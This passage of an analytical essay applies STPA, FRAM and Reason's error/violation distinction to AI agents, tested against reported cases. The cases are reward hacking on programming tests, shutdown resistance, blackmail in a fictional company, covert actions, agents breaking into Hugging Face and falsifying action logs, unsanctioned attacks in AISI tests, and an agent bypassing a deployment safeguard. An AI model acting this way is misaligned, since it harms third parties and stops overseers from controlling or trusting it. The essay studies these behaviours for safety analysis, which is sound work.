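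Goals come into the analysis anyway. In one row of their table, Barrett and colleagues describe an AI whose goals differ from those the designer intended and the operators assumed. It follows commands only when they support its goals or don't interfere with them. The command here is the kill switch, and the unsafe control action is that the operators don't use it, or leave the AI running too long. They record the cause as "Controller process model failure". Since the controller is human, the recorded fault is the operators' false belief about the AI's goal, even though the AI has the wrong goal. An analyst could have similarly attributed the gentle Autobrake's behaviour to its supervisors' false belief.

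This choice matters because operators who think an AI shares their goals have no reason to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues explain how operators could come to believe this. In outer misalignment, the developers mean to train the AI for one objective, X, but reward a slightly different one, X′. In inner misalignment, training produces an AI that pursues some other objective, Y. The Autobrake whose developers rewarded passenger comfort is an example of outer misalignment. The Autobrake that learned gentle braking only because its training runways were long is closer to inner misalignment. In both cases, the tests before deployment don't include situations where the objectives lead to different behaviour, so the AI appears to operators to pursue X.

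As with Autobrake, the operators can respond without knowing how the AI works inside. For example, they can test it in situations where X and X′ should lead to different behavior.

### What the operators' false belief leaves out

Correcting the operators' belief may not be enough to restore control. Suppose they find out that the AI has a goal of its own and press the kill switch. Barrett and colleagues describe this AI as obeying only commands that don't interfere with its goals, and being switched off probably would. The operators' process model is now accurate and their command is correct, but the AI may keep running. STPA classes this as the second type of loss scenario, in which a correct command isn't carried out. The row instead lists the problem under the first type, an unsafe control action.

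Barrett and colleagues partly deal with this by describing the same AI a second time, as a controlled process that doesn't execute commands. This fits the failed kill switch better. But the general causes they list for a controlled process are inadequate operation, behaviour the designer did not intend, and change over time, all of which could equally apply to a valve. A separate column records relevant characteristics of the AI, which for this row are outer misalignment, agency and situational awareness. The analyst can therefore note there that the AI's goals diverge, but that column is outside STPA's own list of causes.

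Their worked example shows how broad a single cause can be. A hypothetical intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and alert human staff to any bomb threats. The operators check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The table gives four of the reasons the agent might depart from its instructions, with a plausible response to each in the last column.

| Reason for departing | What the agent does | Causes that Barrett and colleagues record | Possible response |
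|---|---|---|---|
| It understands the safety constraint better than the operators do | Doesn't flag a term that would swamp staff with false alarms | Flawed process model | Withdraw the instruction |
| It optimises only part of the task | Flags the right terms but leaves out the reasoning that staff need | Inadequate operation and flawed process model | Train it on the whole task |
| It ranks its goals differently | Withholds flags that would identify people, to protect their privacy | Inadequate operation and flawed process model | Retrain it, and have something else check the chats meanwhile |
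| It has a separate goal | Ignores one group's chats and hides this from the sampling | Inadequate operation and flawed process model | Stop it by a means that doesn't need its cooperation |

The operators have a flawed process model in all four cases. In the first, the agent is right, and operators who force it to comply make a missed threat more likely. The category "inadequate operation" distinguishes this case from the other three, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that leaves out some paperwork from one that conceals a bomb plot.

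The fourth case also mixes beliefs and goals. The agent has developed a goal of learning more through the internet and by talking to agents in other systems. After reading misinformation, it decides that a certain group has no malicious intent, whatever its members say in their chats. It then manipulates information so that the sampling won't show that it has stopped flagging them. Accurate information might fix the problem if the agent is still trying to catch bombers and is only wrong about this group, but if it is hiding its decisions to protect its opportunities to learn, accurate information might only help it hide them better. Because the analysis treats the agent as part of the controlled process, it gives the agent no beliefs to examine. An analyst who had drawn the agent as a controller would have had to write down its beliefs, and could then have asked whether they explained the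 concealment.

The AI's goal can also affect how well the operators' feedback works. Suppose the operators read a random 5 per cent of unflagged conversations, and the agent has failed to flag 100 that contain threats. If these are ordinary errors, the chance that at least one is in the sample is over 99 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also describe an agent that can predict which conversations the operators will sample and behaves well only on those, which makes the chance zero. The operators can't find out which of these agents they have by adding "flawed process model" to the list of causes, but doing so should at least lead them to ask why they believed the agent was working.

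Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many rows of their table fitted the example. This is weak evidence, since they wrote both the table and the example, and the agency in the example is imaginary. They call the table preliminary and don't claim their framework is the best one.

### Rules that ignore the agent's aims

An analyst can also try to make the AI's goal irrelevant. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider an LLM agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, the user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague.

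Doshi and colleagues adapt the early steps of STPA. They ask what the user and the other people at the meetings value, turn those values into losses, and derive requirements from them. They don't draw a control structure. They attribute the agent's unsafe behaviour to mistakes by the model or to attacks, and don't consider its goals.

Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent should intercept every tool call and apply rules to it. One rule stops private details from going to anyone who isn't attending the event. Another requires the agent to notify all attendees whenever it changes an event. The software would let some actions through automatically and ask the user to confirm others. They modelled this in Alloy, a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them,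 it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the software for real agents, where it would also depend on private data being labelled correctly.

These rules would stop a leak whether it came from a mistake, an attack or a divergent goal, but they cover only the losses someone has specified. Suppose the developers scored the agent on how rarely its changes caused new clashes, and it learned to move meetings to next month, when everyone's calendar is nearly empty. It would satisfy both rules, because it would notify everyone and reveal nothing private, but it would make the user's calendar useless. The developers could add a rule limiting how far the agent may move a meeting, but like the engineer who kept adding braking rules to Autobrake, they would first have to think of that rule. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with one narrow task partly because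 precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

### The AI as a controller

An AI's goal should be harder to overlook when analysts model the AI as the controller. Rismani and colleagues describe the insulin agent's map of its environment as its process model and its reward model as its control algorithm. Yet in their guideline for analysts, they say that a process model specifies the controller's objective. They therefore place the goal in the control algorithm in their example but in the process model in their guideline. Leveson creates the same problem by drawing her thermostat's set point in two places.

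The ambiguity matters more for a learned controller. Developers use a reward to score the agent during training, so the reward is evidence of the goal they assigned, but many trained agents don't use it when they act. Suppose the developers reward the agent for keeping blood sugar within a safe range, but in the training data a steady level was nearly always a safe one. The agent might learn to keep blood sugar steady, and then do nothing for a patient whose level is steady but too high. An analyst who copied the reward into the control algorithm would have recorded the assigned goal and missed this behavior.

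The insulin agent makes one kind of decision, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study agentic AI, which can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI coding agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) later studied an agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The study reconstructed a generic company from public documents, so its results show what could go wrong, not what has gone wrong at a particular developer.

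Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The team and the engineer can both shut down the agent. The engineer also gives it instructions and changes its permissions, and the team can replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent controls the company's codebase by writing code and running commands. It is therefore both a controller and a controlled process, like the flight crew, who control the aircraft and are under air traffic control.

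The agent therefore has unsafe control actions of its own. It might write code containing a backdoor (a hidden way into the system), run commands beyond its task, or keep writing after the engineer tells it to stop. To find the causes of the agent's and the humans' unsafe actions, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they verified. A second instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 types using Thomas's four classes, as Harrington did.

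| Class | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command despite correct feedback | 10 | Too much trust in past performance; slow decision procedures; incentives not to act |
| Unsafe command after inadequate feedback | 9 | A signal arrives late, is false, or gets lost among routine data |
| Safe command that goes wrong on the way | 7 | The command reaches the wrong instance, or shutdown requires the agent's cooperation |
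| Safe command that goes wrong after it arrives | 9 | Harmful code has already spread, or the agent finds a way around a restriction |

Some of these scenarios don't depend on the agent's goal. In the scenario Carlucci and colleagues highlight, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. Public documents suggest that about 30 minutes can pass between the end of an interaction and a human review. A fast agent could do a lot of damage by mistake in that time.

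A controller with correct information and the wrong aim belongs in the first class. This class includes "incentive misalignment", in which a controller knows the safe action but faces personal or organisational costs for taking it. However, the published table links this type only to unsafe actions by the engineer and the safety team, such as failing to shut the agent down. When the AI runs commands that go beyond its task, the table attributes this to a false belief, either because the AI misunderstood the scope of the task or because it relied on information from the wrong context.

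The table lists only one explanation for the backdoor, which is that the controller has come to trust the controlled process too much and stopped checking its output. Strictly, the controller here is the agent and the controlled process is the codebase, but an agent that trusts the codebase too much seems more likely to introduce a vulnerability by accident than to write a backdoor. The explanation makes more sense if the controller is the engineer who trusts the agent. That could explain how the backdoor got into the codebase, but not why the agent wrote it.

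The table's closest entry to a learned goal is "completion / eagerness bias", in which the controller's learned policy prioritizes finishing the task, or starting it quickly, over obeying a stop signal or waiting for complete information. This plausibly explains why an agent would keep writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task. It is also a more useful diagnosis than "inadequate control algorithm" for finding a fix, because developers could train the agent on tasks that people interrupt.

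Other types describe behaviour that suggests a goal, but from the humans' side. For example, the agent detects that someone is about to shut it down and quickly acts before they can. The table links this to the engineer and the safety team failing to shut the agent down, but doesn't give the agent's reason for acting.

These gaps might come from the grouping, since reducing 250 scenarios to 35 could have removed some that mentioned the agent's goal. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using language models may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they present the types as candidates, not a complete list. They also emphasise people and procedures deliberately, because they argue that most existing frameworks for this risk already concentrate on misaligned models and neglect the organisations that deploy them. That is a good reason to study review delays, but an engineer who used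 only their table would have few prompts to ask what the agent was trying to achieve.

### FRAM and the assumption of good faith

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. With the first, they examined published safety policies for missing responsibilities. They found, for example, a named official who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named person who can pause or restrict its use. They used the second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed.

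FRAM produced four patterns, some of which resemble Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary of safe work. In the first, the company grants more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, removes monitoring rules that haven't caught anything, and sends more code to the same number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. In the second, the company upgrades the model overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. In the third, people gradually come to judge the agent's work against its own earlier code and tests. In the fourth, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

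Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, not from anyone deliberately working against the controls. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. The four patterns don't require such an agent, so they remain useful warnings about well-behaved ones. But the assumption is not safe for every agent, since the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used already record models getting around restrictions on where their code can run.

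The fourth pattern shows how a strategic agent would differ from one doing its best. An agent doing its best will sometimes write a misleading explanation, but it will also sometimes mention what the reviewer should worry about. A strategic agent would write the explanation to draw attention away from the backdoor. Because monitoring in this model happens after a session ends, the agent could also choose changes that the reviewer was likely to approve before the monitoring results arrived. A company that measured how often reviewers missed ordinary mistakes would therefore underestimate how often they would miss a backdoor.

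STPA doesn't require an analyst to assume that an agent acts in good faith. Its worst-case approach lets the analyst include an agent that writes backdoors on purpose, and Carlucci and colleagues' entry for backdoored code would cover one. But most of the explanations they list for the agent's own unsafe actions would fit an agent doing its best: it misunderstood the task, had outdated information, or was too eager to finish. Harrington's prompts for human controllers are similarly biased toward good-faith explanations.

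## Whether AI rule breaking is error or violation

An analyst can safely assume that an AI agent acts in good faith only if agents that break rules mostly do so by accident. Reason's distinction between errors and violations addresses this, but it depends on what a person knew and intended, and it is far from clear that an AI system knows or intends anything the way a person does. We can still use the distinction if we replace knowledge and intention with things an investigator could observe.

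### Four checks

An investigator can first check whether the system connected the rule with the case at hand. The rule's presence in the instructions isn't enough to show this. There should be evidence in the system's output, such as a plan that it describes as forbidden. The investigator can also reword the rule to make it clearer. If the breach then disappears, it was probably a misunderstanding.

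To count as a violation, the rule breaking must also come from a system that was able to comply. A model that loses track of an instruction halfway through a long task has had something like a lapse. But a system may be able to follow a rule even if it can't finish the task that way. British Rail's shunters could always have stayed out from between the wagons, though this would have left some wagons uncoupled, and an agent given an impossible task can report that it is impossible.

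To count as a violation, the breach should also have served some other objective. Accidental breaches sometimes help and sometimes hurt, so if a system's breaches nearly always raise its score, its behaviour is probably aimed at raising the score. That objective may still be the one its designers assigned, just as the shunters were pursuing an objective they had been assigned.

Finally, the investigator asks whether behaviour changed with the chance of detection. Reason's definition of a violation doesn't require such a change, and many drivers speed openly. The question is still useful because tests and spot checks are a good guide only to systems that behave the same way when unobserved.

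In the earlier notation, a = d(b, g), the investigator wants to know whether the system's beliefs (b) included the rule, whether a compliant action (a) was available, what the goal (g) was, and whether the action changes when only the beliefs about being watched change. If the system represented the rule, was able to follow it, and gained something by breaking it, the breach corresponds to a violation, whether or not the system has a mind.

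Some well-known cases fail the check on the rule. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI collected points by driving in circles and never finished the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The AI had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant to play it, so it had no rule to violate.

### Cheating on programming tests

Language models are different, because they can usually describe what their users want. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI agents could write software and do AI research on their own. It reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models sometimes engaged in reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that the scoring system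 had already worked out, and kept the system from timing it properly.

After o3 had produced that plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. An answer given afterwards is weaker evidence than a remark made beforehand, because the question itself could have prompted o3 to consider the user's intention. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted, and those cases look more like mistakes.

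METR then tried to make the rule clearer on one task by adding one of four instructions to the prompt, and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt instead said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, and METR concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived. Still, hacking caused by a misunderstanding should have become much rarer once the instruction ruled that misunderstanding out.

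The model could generally have complied. It hacked in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, and when it couldn't write a fast program, it could have handed in a slower one. The people who attempted the same tasks for METR had a financial reason to cheat too, and METR knows of only one who used this kind of hack. (On rare occasions, people found easier methods, such as starting the clock late.)

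METR left one task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models' rule breaking was, in Reason's terms, a violation or a lapse. The task allowed only a small set of programming operations, but models often used forbidden ones, and the scorer sometimes failed to detect them. The models might have learned that using forbidden operations could improve their score (a violation), or they might have forgotten the instruction (a lapse).

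o3's objective appears to be the score. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a second set of tasks, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. But METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder and ran in a different software setup. The model received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR's explanation is that training had rewarded similar cheating and the behavior carried over.

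METR did not vary the chance of detection. The agents openly described their hacks in their output and in their chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, so they don't appear to have been concealing them. But METR warns that this could change if developers penalise the hacks they catch. OpenAI has found that such training can produce models that cheat in ways its monitor has more trouble detecting.

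### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Clearer instructions had a very different effect in another experiment, even with the same model. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a simple task and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was, and on where it appeared in the prompt.

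Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests whether models behaved this way because they had two instructions and hadn't been told which took priority, rather than because they were trying to survive. In its version of the experiment, the model had to solve some maths problems and submit the answers at the end. When it received the third problem, it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant never submitting anything. The researchers counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance.

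| Instruction to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either. If these models had a strong drive to preserve themselves, the threat of replacement should have brought the resistance back. But zero failures in 1,000 episodes can't rule out a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, and Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might return in a modified environment. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance.

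The 84 per cent row is the hardest to classify. Gemini was explicitly instructed to comply, but not told that this took priority over the maths. In 16 per cent of episodes it did something else first, sometimes trying to disable the shutdown program. It was still pursuing the assigned objective, since whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning referred to finishing the task or saving its progress. The shunters were in a similar position.

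Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One objected that being shut down interferes with almost any task, so a capable agent will keep finding reasons to avoid it, and developers can't write a clarifying sentence for every harmful act that would help an agent finish its work. Another replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is a narrower tendency than preserving oneself whenever the chance arises, and that the narrower tendency explains everything in the experiment. The second reader's account fits the data better, but the first is right that developers can't write a clarification for every case, which is also the weakness of adding braking rules to Autobrake one at a time.

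### Fictional companies and suspected tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In its best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. In a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic attributes the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rules out confusion or error. Anthropic also says it knew of no such case in real use.

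The agent could have complied by not sending the email, and the runs with an explicit prohibition suggest that it had the rule. The threat also served an objective, but the scenario makes it hard to tell whether that was avoiding replacement or pursuing the business goal in its instructions, because an agent that avoids replacement can keep working on that goal.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are sceptical of this kind of research and compare it to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, often without proper controls or a clear theory of what they were testing. A related objection is that the model may be playing a role. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and a scenario with an affair, a deadline and an AI reading the email resembles a story whose next scene is easy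 to predict. If the model is continuing that story, the apparent objective belongs to a character, and the model might behave quite differently in an office where nothing dramatic is happening.

This is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to call the behaviour harmless, because an agent with a real email account would send a real threat whether or not it was playing a part. Some of Anthropic's figures also count against the simplest version of the objection, which is that the model made threats only because it took them for fiction. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the objection were right, the second rate should have been higher than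 the first.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. It is an imperfect substitute for the check on detection, because a system that suspects a test may change two beliefs at once. It may expect someone to be watching, which should make it behave better if it is trying to avoid detection. It may also expect that nobody will get hurt, which could make it less careful. Anthropic's figures fit the first effect, but Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and something else in a run could have influenced both the conclusion and the threat.

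The shutdown experiment suggests the opposite. Google DeepMind found that when Gemini had no advance instruction to comply, 33 per cent of its failures to do so included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was instructed to comply, the figure was 89 per cent of the remaining failures. In many of these episodes, Gemini seems to have treated the shutdown as a puzzle it was supposed to get around.

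*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of awareness directly. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained models to reason about principles against such behaviour before acting. After this training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found that increasing this awareness made covert actions rarer, while reducing it made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

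### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

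Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that it should use only one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, which the test's developers had not intended. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found a channel for exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

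The evidence that the agents represented the rule is unusually direct. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task in the records they searched for this. Another agent gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A chain of thought may not accurately show how a model reached its decision, but the agents wrote these remarks before they acted and without being asked.

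The agents could also have complied, even though many could not have succeeded. Restraint was rare, but one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner for access and asked the group first. A third vetoed this as social engineering, and the second obeyed.

To study motive, the investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the software that would judge whether they had passed, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, but learning about the scorer appeared to be the main one for about 60. Other AI agents classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check their work in detail.

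The agents' interest in the scorer rested partly on a false belief. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without using the specified weakness. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the proof the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have handed in the proof and passed. Telling the agents the truth about the scorer would have corrected this flaw in their process model and could well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would then have cheated successfully.

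Agents weren't always trying only to pass their own tests, either. Several took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, to gather information for the others. METR reports one researcher's remark that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. Models may also have learned this behaviour from people. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew the others existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

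The agents clearly responded to the prospect of detection by software. At least 20 per cent expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it as a trial. Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, the clearest being the harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious files. But only three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

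There are two reasons to be cautious about that difference. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and cannot rule out that the model gave a misleading account of them, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were instances of that same model. The other 95 per cent were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, so METR could not rerun the test with a solvable task, a clearer rule or a visible human supervisor. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and which training produced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation.

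### Misconfigured tests at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a similar problem in its own work. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

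It is less clear that the agents at AISI had a rule to break. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A human security tester would know without being told that a stranger's software project was off limits, and the models can probably state that norm too. But the agents at AISI had only this general norm, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told explicitly which weakness to use.

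Some of the prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Those runs look more like the maths problems with a shutdown, where the instructions conflicted. But in other runs, agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation.

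When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It may have been reacting to detection, or it may have been playing a simulated attacker, a role that includes deceiving the defender. AISI is not yet certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it believed it was in an exercise, it might have hidden its tracks from a fictional maintainer without having any tendency to hide anything from AISI.

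Less is known about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without the instructions and the test records, outsiders cannot tell whether the model misread its instructions or disregarded them.

### The checks case by case

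The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, for which none of the checks can be decided.

| Case | Represented the rule | Could have complied | Served another objective | Changed with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheating on programming tests | Yes on many tasks, no on some | Yes, for the most part | Yes, a higher score | Not tested |
| Gemini resisting shutdown | Yes once told to comply, but not the rule's priority | Yes | Finishing the assigned task | Not tested |
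| Blackmail at the fictional company | Yes where the prompt prohibited it | Yes | Probably, but which one is unclear | Varied with whether the model concluded it was in a test |
| Covert actions by o3 | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Varied with awareness of being tested |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, by giving up on the task | Yes, learning how to fool the scorer | Yes for automated checks, little sign for people |
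| Unsanctioned actions at AISI | Undecided | Yes in some runs, undecided in others | Yes, solving the challenge | Undecided |

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest violation. It closely resembles what Reason calls a situational violation, in which people can't do the job within the rules, and the remark about peers is similar to how a worker might explain a common shortcut. o3's cheating also counts as a violation on many tasks, since telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown even when explicitly told to comply, but it stopped resisting once the prompt gave that instruction priority, so its behaviour is better described as a response to conflicting instructions. In the blackmail case, the main uncertainty is whose objective the threat served.

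None of these cases is sabotage in Reason's sense, because the damage was never the purpose. The agents attacked Hugging Face for information, and would have had little reason to if they had already known how the scorer worked. Developers therefore have some of the same options as a railway or a factory, such as removing impossible tasks, stating which instruction takes priority, and giving an agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

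Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, so it doesn't establish how agents behave in ordinary work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This conclusion doesn't show that any agents did so.

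Removing the reasons for violations will probably prevent many of them, as it does with people. But the agents at AISI that already had a legitimate solution and still targeted real people had no such reason. To prevent violations like theirs, a developer would need to know what training had taught the agents to pursue.

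## Finding out what control algorithm a learned controller follows

An analyst can read the code of ordinary software to see how the controller decides. Leveson and Thomas note that training, procedures and past experience shape people's decision-making, and an analyst can ask about all of these. A learned controller has no code that shows how it decides, but in STPA's fourth step the analyst still has to explain its choices.

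Several methods recover part of that explanation, but none recovers all of it. In the earlier notation, a = d(b, g), some recover only the overall pattern of actions, while others try to recover the beliefs b, the decision rule d or the goal g separately. Most depend on an assumption that the analyst has to justify some other way.

### Testing behaviour

The simplest method is to put the controller in chosen situations and record what it does. This partly fills in D, the function from beliefs to actions with the goal built in, but only for the situations tested.

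A test is most useful when rival explanations predict different actions, as they did for the gentle Autobrake with 1,000 metres of runway left. But somebody has to think of those explanations before choosing the test. The alternative is to test every combination of conditions. Ten values each for landing speed, runway length, surface grip, slope, wind and weight make a million landings, which a simulator could run, but nobody could write a similar list of conditions for an agent that reads email and edits code.

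OpenAI deals with this by testing models on situations from real work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safety testing of Astra, a model OpenAI released that September. For this testing, the company took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of the software tools. A monitor then flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

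OpenAI published four of Astra's flagged actions. In one, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. All four actions helped with the user's task, which is consistent with an agent that pursues its assigned goal and gives too little weight to restrictions. But four examples that OpenAI selected can't rule out other goals.

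The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge that had to pick the real conversation from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better result, OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. This is evidence against that explanation, but it can't rule out suspicions that weren't written down.

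Comparing results across slightly different versions of a test can reveal more than a single rate. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. An analyst could reasonably record that Astra usually obeys an explicit limit on scope but is much less reliable when it has to infer one.

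Apollo Research made a similar comparison with a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the ordinary rate, those 20,000 runs would have included about 34 falsifications, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Astra may have responded to the harm, or the explanation may have made it more obvious that this was a test. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

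### Copying the policy into a readable one

An engineer can train a second, simpler controller to imitate a network and then read the copy, instead of collecting examples of what the network does. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is less than 1,700 metres of runway left?"

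The VIPER algorithm starts with a trained network and its Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state. While the network controls the system, VIPER records the states it reaches and the actions it takes. VIPER then trains a decision tree on these records and puts the tree in control. The tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network would have avoided, so VIPER records what the network would have done in those states and adds those actions to the data. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

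VIPER also concentrates on the states where a wrong action would be costly. It weights each state by

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network from state s and min Q(s, a) is the value of the worst available action. Suppose Autobrake's network pursued the assigned goal. On a long runway, gentle braking might be worth 10 and firm braking 9, a weight of 1. On a short runway, firm braking might be worth 9 and gentle braking, which causes an overrun, −100. The weight is then 109, so short runways would appear far more often in the data that trains the tree.

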